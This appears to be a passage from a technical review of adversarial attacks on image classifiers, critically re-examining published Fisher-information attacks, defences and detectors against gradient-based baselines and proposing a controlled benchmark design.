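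According to Athalye and colleagues, an evaluator should suspect masking if one-step attacks beat iterated ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss. The same applies if larger budgets don't help or an unlimited budget doesn't give 100% success. The original results for thermometer encoding already included such a warning, since perturbations made on another network reduced accuracy from 80% to 67%.

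A one-step Fisher attack that beats a well-run PGD attack fits the first symptom of gradient masking. PGD is most likely getting stuck, and the evaluator should look for the cause before crediting the Fisher matrix. The absence of symptoms is weaker evidence about masking than their presence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five symptoms, which researchers have come to treat as a sufficient test, miss some cases of masking in defences that inject noise into the network.

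Randomised defences also give OSSA an accidental advantage over FGM. FGM computes one gradient from one random draw, while OSSA computes a gradient for every class, often over several rounds, so its direction may combine dozens of draws. In a fair comparison, FGM would average gradients over the same number of draws. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step when they tested nine randomised models with AutoAttack, and found robust accuracy more than 10 points below the published figure for seven of them.

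If noise changes a class gradient $g_k$ from one draw to the next, the average of $g_k g_k^\top$ used by the Fisher attack contains the variance of the noise as well as the signal, and the leading eigenvector may align with the noise. The attacker should therefore average each class gradient over draws before building the matrix.

### Training on one-step attacks

How well adversarial training works depends on the attack that supplies the perturbed images. If that attack takes a single gradient step, the network can reduce its training loss either by becoming robust or by changing its gradient so that the step produces a harmless perturbation. Athalye and colleagues note that a network can learn this gradient masking without anyone designing it.

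A model with one input value shows how this works. Suppose the correct logit leads the wrong one by

$$f(\delta) = 1 - \delta + 60\,\delta^3$$

after a perturbation $\delta$, and the budget is 0.3. The slope at zero is −1, so the gradient suggests that moving right will reduce the lead. FGM steps to 0.3, where the lead has grown to 2.32. A step to −0.3 would have made the lead −0.32 and caused an error. Training on FGM examples never penalises this error, because FGM never steps left.

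PGD that starts from the clean input also moves right and gets stuck near 0.07, where the lead is smallest on that side. It succeeds about 38% of the time from a random starting point within the budget, so ten such starts have about a 99% chance of finding the error.

OSSA succeeds on the first attempt because its eigenvector lies on the same line as the gradient and its sign check makes it step in the opposite direction. On a model trained with FGM, OSSA can succeed solely because of this check, and FGM would succeed too if it tried both signs. Any benchmark that includes FGM-trained models should allow this extra trial, which takes one forward pass.

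Some published defences that were trained or tested with single-step attacks proved weak. Cascade adversarial training, one of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues studied, generates strong examples on one network and adds them to the training set of a second. The rest of the second network's adversarial examples are single-step, to save time. Its developers tested it properly and claimed only 16% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, where adversarial training with PGD keeps over 70%. Another defence, which randomly switches off parts of the network, was tested by its developers only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reduced its accuracy to zero at a budget of 0.031.

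### Retraining the defence on the new attack

Zhao and colleagues trained two MNIST networks on FGM examples and also replaced their activation functions, so the training was not the only change. They report that white-box OSSA fooled both networks 100% of the time at a perturbation size of 2.0. That may not be a success rate, because elsewhere in the paper OSSA needs a norm of 2.1 to fool an ordinary MNIST network 90% of the time. The 100% figure comes from a table about transferring perturbations between networks, which perhaps includes only perturbations that had already fooled the network they were made for.

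Even a genuine 100% would leave a question open, because Zhao and colleagues did not train a network on OSSA examples. To compare the attacks, an evaluator needs both kinds of training and both attacks. With invented figures for robust accuracy, the result might be:

| | Attacked with FGM | Attacked with OSSA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on FGM | 80% | 40% |
| Trained on OSSA | 40% | 80% |

The two rows together show that each network is weak against the attack it was not trained on. The first row alone would make OSSA look much stronger than FGM. If the OSSA-trained network had kept 80% accuracy under both attacks, OSSA would have a real advantage, because training against it would also protect against FGM but not the other way round.

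The evaluator should match the two training runs in budget, norm, number of training images and tuning. A third network trained on PGD is also useful. If OSSA beats FGM on the FGM-trained network but not on the PGD-trained one, the weakness probably comes from one-step training rather than from training on gradient attacks in general.

### Adapting the baseline to the defence

A baseline can also lose because the evaluator ran it unchanged against an unusual defence. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers that include adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected 13 recent defences and broke every one, although most of the defences' developers had tested them with attacks they considered adaptive. A common mistake was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence without asking whether it suited the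 new one.

These three results are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255:

| Defence | Accuracy before adaptation | Accuracy after | Main changes to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Average the gradient over 20,000 random points near the input |
| Distance-based logits | 24% | Under 0.5% | Minimise the distance to each wrong class's centre |
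| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Remove unstable final layers, change the loss and try all nine wrong classes |

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to the input alter which activations survive, so the loss jumps from one level to another and the gradient describes only the level the input is on. Averaging over a wider area recovers the general slope. The defence did damage of its own, since adversarial training without it leaves a network with much more than 0.16%.

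The error-correcting defence combines many networks, each trained to answer a different yes-or-no question about the class. Its code applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and then another logarithm, which made the gradients numerically unstable. The developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which was a clear warning that their evaluation was unreliable. At that budget an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no ten-class model should do much better than 10%. Removing the unstable layers and using a logit-difference loss brought accuracy at a smaller budget below 20%, and attacking with nine targets and five restarts for each lowered it further.

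k-Winners-Take-All is also the defence on which AutoAttack left 18.50% robust accuracy. A new Fisher attack that left 10% would beat the standard ensemble by more than eight points, yet the adapted gradient attack on a similar network left almost nothing. Anyone who claims a win on an unusual defence therefore has to adapt the gradient attack first.

Both attacks use gradients from the same network, so they can share some adaptations, which reduces the work. Evaluators can replace a troublesome layer with a smooth one, divide the logits or average over random draws in the code around the model, so that both attacks benefit. Equal effort also means giving each attack the same number of alternative losses, restarts and hours of human attention. Human attention is hard to measure, so evaluators should at least list what they tried for each attack, including what did not work.

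In every case that Tramèr and colleagues studied, the adapted attack was simpler than the one it replaced. They kept their attacks as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent on a well-chosen loss and added complexity only when that did not work. This is a reason to doubt any claim that a defence failed because the attacker chose directions in a more elaborate way.

### A defence against the largest eigenvalue

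If a large eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix makes a model vulnerable, training could try to keep it small. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information Matrix*, set out to do this. The team overlaps with OSSA's. Computing the eigenvalue for every training image would be too slow, so they replaced the input's Fisher matrix with the small Fisher matrix of the output probabilities, and its largest eigenvalue with its trace. The training loss becomes

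$$L + \mu \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{p_i}$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The first replacement undermines the theory. With two classes, the penalty is $1/p + 1/(1-p) = 1/\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)$, and the largest eigenvalue of the input's Fisher matrix is $p(1-p)\,\|\nabla f\|_2^2$, where $f$ is the difference between the logits. If $\nabla f$ stays the same, lowering the penalty raises the eigenvalue it was supposed to suppress. Training can still reduce the eigenvalue by shrinking $\nabla f$, but the formula does not guarantee this, and the experiments measure attack success rates, not the eigenvalue.

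The penalty certainly discourages confident predictions. With ten classes and $\mu = 0.02$, a value used in the MNIST experiments, the loss for a single image is lowest when the correct class has a probability of about 0.31 and each of the others about 0.077. The network keeps its accuracy of nearly 99% because the correct class only has to be the most likely one.

The defence works well against OSSA. With a penalty of 0.022, OSSA fooled the MNIST network less than 10% of the time even at an ℓ2 norm of 6, which is enough to change every pixel value by 0.21. But with a penalty of 0.02, FGM, FGSM and a one-step targeted attack each fooled it more than 60% of the time at the same perturbation size. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and attribute it to the defence being derived from OSSA.

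FGM is clearly the stronger attack on this network, and OSSA succeeds on FGM-trained networks, but neither result is evidence that the attack is stronger in general. The network's low confidence may explain part of the gap here. When the nine wrong classes share 69% of the probability, the Fisher direction can mostly shift probability among them, which increases the KL divergence without bringing the network closer to a misclassification.

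Another result suggests that OSSA searched this network badly. At a norm of 1.0, white-box OSSA found no adversarial examples on the defended network, but about 8% of the OSSA examples made on the original network fooled it. The defended network's clean error rate of about 1% is far too low to explain this, so adversarial perturbations of that size existed and white-box OSSA missed them.

Shen and colleagues also ran nine standard attacks from Foolbox and report that the defence increased the average distance for all of them. They give the ℓ2 distance for the Carlini–Wagner attack as 0.00145 before the defence and 0.00204 after. These figures are probably mean squared changes per pixel. They can't be ordinary ℓ2 norms, because 0.00145 is less than half of one brightness level in a single pixel. On that assumption, FGM's average norm on the original network is 2.14, close to the 2.11 that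 Zhao and colleagues report for MNIST. The Carlini–Wagner norm rises from 1.07 to 1.26, an increase of 19% rather than the 41% increase in the published figures. None of the attacks was adapted to the defence, so even the 19% is only an upper limit on the improvement it provides.

### Detectors built on Fisher information

A detector is meant to recognise and reject adversarial images. Researchers usually evaluate detectors by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect detection gives 100%.

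Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to separate adversarial images from clean images and images with random noise. Its features were the 20 largest eigenvalues of the input's Fisher matrix. The AUC was between 93% and 99% on MNIST for five attacks, and between 80% and 99% on CIFAR-10. The classifier beat a combination of two older detection methods in nine of ten comparisons. When they trained it on one attack and tested it on another, the AUC on MNIST was still between 89% and 99%. With ten classes, though, at most nine of the eigenvalues are nonzero, so at least 11 of the 20 features contain only rounding error.

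Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, detect adversarial images with the Fisher matrix of the network's weights. They treat an image as suspicious if the trained weights do not suit it, which they measure by the matrix's trace and by its size in the direction of a training step. Against an iterated form of FGSM, the AUC was 92% to 94% on MNIST, 77% to 79% on CIFAR-10, and 82% to 86% on Fruits-360, a dataset with 116 classes of fruit and vegetables. The MNIST attack was weak, reducing accuracy only from 98.5% to 52.5%. Martin and Elster counted the failed attempts as adversarial images, so their detector was partly detecting perturbations that caused no misclassification.

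Neither pair of experiments includes an attack designed to avoid the detector. With two classes, both the eigenvalue and the trace that Martin and Elster use contain the factor $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.0099 for a clean image that the model classifies with probability 0.99. If an attack stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, the probability is near 0.5 and the factor is near 0.25, about 25 times as high. The detectors may largely be detecting images near a boundary. An obvious attack to try would continue until the wrong class has a probability of 0.99, which returns the factor to 0.0099. This requires a larger perturbation, and the other factor, the squared length of a gradient, could still make the image detectable.

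Similar detectors have failed in this way. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke rejects images whose logits change too much under random noise, and its developers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that minimum-norm attacks are detectable because they stop unusually close to the decision boundary, and PGD because it makes the model unusually confident. They instead chose a clean image from another class and perturbed the input until its logits matched that image's. The detector caught at most 17% of the resulting adversarial examples, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise. Athalye and colleagues found that another detector missed high-confidence adversarial examples even though the attack did not try to evade it.

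Logit matching would be a natural first test of the Fisher detectors, because it gives the perturbed image the same probabilities as a real image of the wrong class. If a benchmark includes a detector, an attack should count as successful only when it fools both the classifier and the detector. The Fisher attack and PGD should then both be allowed to include the detector in their loss.

### Defences that have held up

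Adversarial training with PGD has the best record among the defences in these re-evaluations. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims made for it. Croce and Hein lowered the robust accuracy of the original CIFAR-10 model by only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. By contrast, robust accuracy fell by more than 30 points for eight of the 49 deterministic models they tested.

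These corrections also changed the ranking of the defences. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, seven had published robust accuracies above that of the original PGD-trained model but fell below it under AutoAttack. The highest published figure, 68.7%, fell to 36.45%. A Fisher attack that reduced this model's accuracy from 68.7% to 45% would have looked strong compared with the published figure, even though an existing gradient attack already reduced it further.

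The ℓ2 models are a better test for a real advantage, since the Fisher direction solves an ℓ2 problem. The five ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 models showed little sign of serious masking, as AutoAttack's results were only 0.1 to 3.9 points below the published ones.

*RobustBench* makes such models easy to obtain. Its leaderboard covered more than 120 models when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used it as a test bed. For each model, the leaderboard listed the robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the best-known value. A new attack has to beat the best-known value, which is lower than AutoAttack's if someone has found a better attack on that model.

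Researchers disagree about how far a standard test can replace attacks adapted to each defence. Croce and Hein wanted a procedure that works without tuning, because even papers that tried to follow the published guidelines had evaluated their defences badly. Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they studied. The k-Winners-Take-All result supports their view for unusual defences. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, automatic testing seems to measure robustness much more accurately. If a Fisher attack lowered accuracy further than any known attack on several of these networks, the result would be hard to dismiss as a fault in the defence.

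## What the published Fisher-information comparisons show

Only a few published experiments attack a network along the Fisher direction, and the results of the main one consist of twelve numbers. Other studies use Fisher information to predict robustness, to train networks or to reduce the number of queries an attack needs, so their good results do not show that the Fisher direction gives a stronger attack.

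### OSSA against FGM

Zhao and colleagues attacked three networks: LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, on MNIST; a shortened VGG, a plain deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10; and a pretrained 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They used a binary search to find the smallest ℓ2 perturbation with which each attack fooled the network:

| Dataset | Mean norm, FGM | Mean norm, OSSA | Reduction | Success rate, FGM | Success rate, OSSA |
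|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.80 | 14.7% | 94.98% | 95.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 4.5% | 95.21% | 97.85% |
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.47 | 2.1% | 100% | 100% |

This is a reasonable way to compare two attack steps, because both attacks are run on the same networks under the same norm, and the search keeps the result from depending on one chosen budget. On all three datasets, OSSA has the smaller mean and a success rate at least as high as the other attack's.

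The reliability of these differences depends on the number of images, which the paper does not give. If Zhao and colleagues used all 10,000 test images, the gap in success rate is about ten times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) on CIFAR-10 and a little over twice on MNIST. With 1,000 images, the CIFAR-10 gap would still be about three standard errors, but the MNIST gap would be less than one. The ImageNet means are so close that the unrounded gap could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.02.

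OSSA's advantage in mean norm shrinks from about 15% on MNIST to 2% on ImageNet. The two comparisons differ in the number of classes, the network and the images, and Zhao and colleagues sampled classes only on ImageNet. Sampling pushes OSSA towards the gradient when predictions are confident, so it could produce the small gap by itself. Running OSSA on a few hundred ImageNet images with all the class gradients would show whether it does.

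The large gap on MNIST also needs checking. The LeNet classifies more than 99% of test images correctly, and a network that accurate can easily have logit gaps of 20 or more. With logit gaps that large, 32-bit rounding can make FGM's gradient point in the wrong direction while leaving OSSA's eigenvector intact. Repeating FGM in 64-bit arithmetic would show how much of the 15% remains.

Zhao and colleagues also plot iterated OSSA against the basic iterative method and an iterated targeted attack, but they give no numerical values for these curves. The strongest gradient attack in the comparison is therefore a fixed-step method that uses fewer passes per iteration than OSSA. They tested their detector against a stronger candidate, an optimisation-based attack, but left it out of the attack comparison.

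### Transfer between networks

In the black-box experiment, Zhao and colleagues made OSSA perturbations of size 2.0 on one MNIST network and tried them on another. They used LeNet, VGG and a version of each that they had trained on FGM examples:

| Perturbations made on | Tested on | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | The other ordinary network | 54% and 62% |
| Ordinary networks | FGM-trained networks | 15% to 29% |
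| FGM-trained networks | Ordinary networks | 74% to 88% |
| FGM-trained network | The other FGM-trained network | 90% and 94% |

Perturbations made on the FGM-trained networks transfer very well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that OSSA perturbations occupy a single subspace that FGM training doesn't specifically defend against, though they say the pattern needs further study. Their suggestion doesn't fit the third row, where the networks that fail had no adversarial training. Perturbations that fool a more robust network may instead transfer well because they have to change features many networks rely on. The FGM-trained networks also all use a different activation function from the other networks, which may help perturbations transfer between them.

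Transfer results for FGM perturbations would distinguish between these explanations. If FGM perturbations transferred in the same pattern, the pattern would not depend on the Fisher matrix. Zhao and colleagues say that they set the same perturbation size for "all the tested attack methods", but the table gives results only for OSSA.

### A second step

Tron and colleagues compared TSSA with OSSA on the XOR problem, where a point in the unit square belongs to one class if exactly one of its coordinates is near 1. They attacked a network with eight hidden neurons at 5,000 random points, using budgets of up to 0.5. At the best budget, TSSA's success rate was about half a percentage point higher over the whole square and almost one percentage point higher in a smaller square around the centre, or about 25 and 50 more successful attacks.

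One of the paper's rules for the second step could have let TSSA exceed its budget by almost 40%, but the gain of only half a point in success rate suggests that TSSA stayed within it. If the classes form four quadrants, 36% of points lie within 0.10 of a boundary and 48% within 0.14, so a perturbation 40% too long could have raised the success rate by about 12 points.

The gain near the centre has a simple geometric cause. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two inputs measured from the centre of the square, and suppose the model predicts the correct class wherever $uv > 0$, with a logit difference proportional to $uv$. From the point (0.06, 0.03), with a budget of 0.15, the attacks go as follows:

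| Attack | After 0.09 | End point | $uv$ at the end | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSSA | (0.020, −0.050) | (−0.007, −0.104) | 0.0007 | No |
| TSSA | (0.020, −0.050) | (0.076, −0.072) | −0.0055 | Yes |

OSSA passes through the wrong class's quadrant and ends in the quadrant opposite its starting point, where the predicted label is correct again. TSSA recomputes its direction along the way and ends in the wrong class's quadrant.

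XOR has two classes, so TSSA here amounts to two gradient steps, and a gradient attack with steps of 60% and 40% of the budget should give identical results. The experiment therefore cannot show that Fisher information helps. OSSA fails in this example only because it has to use the whole budget. Any step between 0.034 and 0.134 along the same line causes an error, so an evaluator who tried several step lengths would count both attacks as successful on this point.

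The second test used MNIST and a network with two convolutional and two linear layers. With ten classes, the Fisher direction and the gradient can differ. Tron and colleagues plot success rates over the whole test set for ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 10 and find that TSSA does better. The difference is small at small budgets and clearest at intermediate ones. Comparisons at the largest budgets are of little use because a typical MNIST image has a norm of roughly 9, so a budget of 10 is enough to erase the digit.

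This improves on OSSA, but the comparison again lacks a two-step gradient attack. The comparison with AutoAttack in the 2024 published version is a harder test, provided that TSSA's combined steps stay within the budget.

### Why the eigenvalue tracks the distance

If the Fisher matrix describes vulnerability, an image with a large leading eigenvalue should be easy to attack. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In their plot, the ℓ2 norm of the smallest perturbation that fooled the network falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the eigenvalue. They call the correlation "obvious" but give no coefficient.

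A linear two-class model produces exactly this pattern. Let $m$ be the logit gap and $g$ the length of its gradient, so that the distance to the boundary is $d = m/g$. When the model is confident, $p(1-p)$ is close to $e^{-m}$, and the largest eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_1 = p(1-p)\,g^2 \approx g^2 e^{-gd}, \qquad \log\lambda_1 \approx 2\log g - g\,d$$

If $g$ is about the same for every image, the distance falls linearly as $\log\lambda_1$ rises. With $g = 4$, images at distances 1, 2 and 3 have eigenvalues of 0.28, 0.0054 and 0.0001.

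The observation is probably sound, but much of the relation may come from confidence alone. In this model, plotting the distance against the logarithm of the wrong class's probability would give nearly the same line. The eigenvalue would be a useful predictor if it predicted the distance better than the logit margin divided by the length of its gradient, a ratio that is easier to compute. Zhao and colleagues did not make that comparison.

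Comparing networks is harder, because two networks can differ greatly in confidence at the same distance from a boundary. Wei and colleagues report the median eigenvalue for six ResNet-18 networks, each trained on CIFAR-10 by a different method, and elsewhere in the paper report each method's accuracy under AutoAttack. SCP trains on Fisher perturbations, and SPP trains on perturbations that raise both cross-entropy and KL divergence. TRADES penalises the KL divergence between clean and perturbed predictions, and MI-FGSM and PI-FGSM are variants of iterated FGSM.

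| Training method | Median largest eigenvalue | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| SCP | 0.029 | 70.47% |
| SPP | 0.113 | 70.15% |
| PI-FGSM | 0.133 | 64.22% |
| PGD | 0.144 | 62.37% |
| MI-FGSM | 0.226 | 64.11% |
| TRADES | 0.301 | 64.93% |

The two networks with the smallest eigenvalues are also the most robust, which supports the eigenvalue as a predictor of robustness. The rest of the table does not support it. The TRADES network has the largest eigenvalue but is more robust than the networks trained with PGD, MI-FGSM and PI-FGSM. SCP's eigenvalue is a quarter of SPP's, yet their robust accuracies differ by only 0.32 points.

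### Measuring robustness without an attack

Zhang and colleagues go further and propose the eigenvalue as a measure of robustness that needs no attack. They average it over a set of images in two ways, as the mean of $\lambda_1$ (smaller is better) and as the mean of $1/\lambda_1$ (larger is better). Their main validation compares four CIFAR-10 networks, all trained on Carlini–Wagner examples:

| Network | Mean eigenvalue | Mean reciprocal | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success |
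|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |

VGG16 is the most robust network by every measure. Ranking the four networks by the mean reciprocal gives the same order as the Carlini–Wagner attack, and ranking them by the mean eigenvalue gives that order with ResNet18 and ViT-B/16 swapped. Neither average reproduces the PGD ranking, in which ViT-B/16 is the weakest. The one exact match could be due to chance. There were four chances of a match, since each of the two averages could agree with either attack, and a random order of four networks would match a given ranking with a probability of 1 in 24.

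Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks had been trained on a different attack. This reason is odd, since the measure is meant to be independent of the attack. A better reason would be that PGD had an ℓ∞ budget, while the eigenvalue describes ℓ2 perturbations.

The attack rankings themselves are uncertain. The paper gives a sample size of 500 images, but the percentages in this table look like fractions of fewer than 100. ResNet18's two success rates are 17/74 and 66/74 to two decimal places, and the rates for the other networks fit denominators of 77, 66 and 84. This would happen if the attacks ran on 100 images per network and the rates counted only those classified correctly. The gap of nearly nine points between VGG16 and ResNet18 under Carlini–Wagner would then be only about 1.4 standard errors. (The paper's formula divides all errors after the attack by the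 number of images originally classified correctly, which could give a success rate above 100%, so the code presumably does something else.)

The mean reciprocal also depends heavily on the most confident predictions. In a set of 500 images, one with an eigenvalue of 0.00000002 would add 100,000 to the mean, more than VGG16's whole score. A median would avoid this.

Other parts of the validation go against the measure:

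- From bounds on each network's layers, Zhang and colleagues derive a theoretical ranking that puts VGG16 below ResNet18 and ViT-B/16. In the experiment it is above both. They describe the theory as largely consistent with the results, noting that trained weights and data can change the order.
- For ResNet18, the mean eigenvalue is 5.95 on chest X-rays and 0.73 on CIFAR-100, so the X-ray model should be much easier to attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeds on 37% of the X-rays and 62% of the CIFAR-100 images. The mean reciprocal gets this pair right and so contradicts the mean eigenvalue.
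- Training ResNet18 on Carlini–Wagner examples cut the mean eigenvalue by 66% and the attack's success rate by 68%. Zhang and colleagues treat the similarity as support, but the two percentages measure different things, and rescaling the logits could change the first without affecting the second. PGD still fooled the trained network on 87% of images.

The paper's only correlation coefficients, between 0.80 and 0.95, relate the reciprocal eigenvalue to a measure based on the Lipschitz constant, which describes how steeply the logits can change. Zhang and colleagues compute both from the same input gradients, so a high correlation is expected and provides little evidence about attacks.

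The measure does not save time in Zhang and colleagues' tests either. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet18, computing the white-box eigenvalue took 267 seconds, compared with 83 for PGD and 96 for Carlini–Wagner. The measure may be most useful as a diagnostic, since it identifies the direction in which a prediction is most sensitive. Zhang and colleagues mainly present it as a diagnostic that complements attacks, and they leave testing it on the RobustBench models to future work.

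### Fisher perturbations as training data

Wei and colleagues tested SCP as a defence. For three ResNets on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 was:

| Training method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 62.37% | 64.24% | 62.49% |
| SPP | 70.15% | 70.66% | 70.99% |
| SCP | 70.47% | 71.50% | 72.50% |

SCP is seven to ten points ahead of PGD training while using a single step per training image. Testing with AutoAttack makes this result more convincing, because one-step training can mask gradients and AutoAttack does not rely on gradients alone.

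SPP achieves most of the improvement without computing an eigenvector. It uses ordinary gradient steps and comes within 0.3 to 1.5 points of SCP. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.65 points, and repeated training runs would add more variation. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SPP is slightly ahead on all three networks. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger number of classes makes the Fisher matrix estimate noisier. This doesn't fit their algorithm, which computes the gradient of every class without sampling.

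The training and test budgets also differ, since the training perturbations can have more than three times the ℓ2 norm that the test allows. A method that trains on milder perturbations may do better in this test because it loses less clean accuracy. SCP could be such a method, because it does not check the eigenvector's sign, so some of its training examples may lower the loss. Its ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of 82.69%, compared with 78.87% for PGD training. Running AutoAttack with the ℓ∞ training budget of 8/255 would show whether SCP also protects against the perturbations that PGD training was meant to stop.

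The paper also reports accuracy under a ten-step Carlini–Wagner attack, and these figures look wrong at first. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 keeps 62.37% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 46.20% under Carlini–Wagner. If both attacks had the same perturbation budget, ten steps of Carlini–Wagner would have fooled the network on at least 16% of the test images after AutoAttack had failed on them with about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. That is hard to believe, because in one of AttackBench's tests, Cinà and colleagues gave a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack almost 600 steps, and it scored 81.4 for optimality, compared with 95.8 for APGD.

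The likely explanation is that the Carlini–Wagner attack had no budget. It is a minimum-norm attack, and Wei and colleagues list its learning rate, confidence threshold and number of steps but no limit on the norm. The column would then include perturbations larger than 0.5 and would not measure robust accuracy in the usual sense. The choice of column matters because the Carlini–Wagner results reverse the order of the two new methods on ResNet-18, with 60.33% for SPP and 55.25% for SCP.

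Some of the CIFAR-100 results do not fit this explanation. For ResNet-50, the two columns are almost identical:

| Training method | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 22.21% | 22.20% |
| MI-FGSM | 27.93% | 27.93% |
| DI-FGSM | 28.77% | 28.79% |

The results of two such different attacks would be unlikely to agree to within two images in 10,000 if only one attack had a perturbation budget. Wei and colleagues mention a budget "customized for each dataset" but don't give its values, so the settings may have changed between datasets. Saving the norm of every successful perturbation would show whether both attacks had a budget.

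Wei and colleagues also say in their introduction that the methods enhance "attack transferability". In the experiment, they made AutoAttack examples on ResNet-18 networks and tried them on DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 networks trained with each method. The SCP-trained networks kept 92.2% to 94.7% accuracy on images they had originally classified correctly, compared with 90.6% to 93.2% for TRADES. SCP therefore did modestly better as a defence, but the experiment doesn't test how well Fisher perturbations transfer, because all the perturbations were made with AutoAttack.

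### Query counts for the natural-gradient attack

The black-box attack ZO-NGD uses Fisher information to rescale gradient steps, which is meant to reduce the number of queries. Pu Zhao and colleagues report that it needs significantly fewer queries than the best existing methods. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparative study of black-box attacks, ZO-NGD reached success rates similar to those of three earlier attacks with fewer queries. It succeeded on nearly all images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet within 1,200 queries, which allows at most 29 steps at 41 queries per step.

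The three earlier attacks were ZOO, NES-PGD and Bandits. ZOO estimates the gradient one pixel at a time, which takes so many queries that it is easy to use fewer. NES-PGD estimates the gradient from random directions, and Bandits also reuses information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels. These two are stronger baselines, but they differ from ZO-NGD in more than the Fisher matrix, so a reduction in queries relative to them could come from the loss, the number of random directions or the step size.

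A cleaner control is to run ZO-NGD with a very large value of $\gamma$, the constant it adds to the diagonal of its Fisher matrix. The inverse of the resulting matrix is then almost exactly $I/\gamma$, so the attack becomes ordinary gradient descent with a different learning rate. If the evaluator retunes the learning rate and keeps the same loss and the same 41 queries per step, any difference in the total number of queries would come from the Fisher matrix.

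## A benchmark design for comparing Fisher and gradient attacks

None of the published Fisher comparisons changes only the search direction. OSSA and FGM differ in both direction and objective. SCP and SPP, which Wei and colleagues compare, differ in direction, objective and number of steps. Their test of SPP's combined loss also changes more than one thing, because the "KL only" row is TRADES, which uses a different training loss from the other rows. An experiment that changes one thing at a time could show whether Fisher information makes an attack stronger and which part of the method is responsible.

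### Three factors

The experiment runs every combination of these choices:

| Factor | Choices |
|---|---|
| Direction | Gradient of the objective, or leading eigenvector of the Fisher matrix |
| Objective | Cross-entropy, KL divergence from the clean prediction, or logit difference |
| Steps | One, ten, or as many as 2,000 passes allow |

A gradient attack follows the gradient of its objective, while a Fisher attack moves along the Fisher eigenvector, which is the same for all three objectives (the logit difference has no Fisher matrix of its own). The objective therefore only determines which way a Fisher attack moves along the eigenvector.

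There is a precedent for varying the objective in this way. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, a framework for testing detectors of adversarial images, put four objectives into the same attacks. On a two-class toy problem, PGD needed an ℓ∞ budget of 1.2 to bring accuracy down to 50% with cross-entropy, but a budget of 5 with Gini impurity, which rewards uncertain predictions. Another of their objectives is the Fisher–Rao distance between the clean prediction $p$ and the perturbed prediction $q$:

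$$2\arccos\Bigl(\sum_k \sqrt{p_k q_k}\Bigr)$$

For small perturbations this is approximately $\sqrt{\delta^\top G\,\delta}$, so maximising it is nearly the same as maximising the KL divergence. The experiment therefore leaves it out.

All attacks minimise the ℓ2 norm, the norm for which the Fisher eigenvector is the right solution. They share a step rule adapted from DDN, the top-ranked ℓ2 attack in AttackBench on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet:

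1. Start from a random perturbation of length 0.01, the same one for every attack. The start can't be the clean image, because the divergence has zero gradient there.
2. Compute the direction $u$ and try 20 lengths between 0.02 and 10 along both $u$ and $-u$. Then narrow down the shortest successful length with six rounds of bisection, which locates it to within about 0.5%. A one-step attack ends here.
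3. At each later step $t$ of $N$, compute a new $u$, move along it, and rescale the perturbation to the allowed length $r$:

$$\delta \leftarrow r\,\frac{\delta + \alpha_t u}{\|\delta + \alpha_t u\|_2}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{a\,r}{2}\Bigl(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{N}\Bigr)$$

4. Multiply $r$ by 0.95 if the image now fools the model and by 1.05 if it doesn't.
5. After the last step, search over the length of the final perturbation in the same way, and return the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run.

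The initial $r$ is the length found in step 2, or 1 if no length worked. This attack is close to DDN when its direction is the cross-entropy gradient, so the Fisher attacks are compared with a strong baseline.

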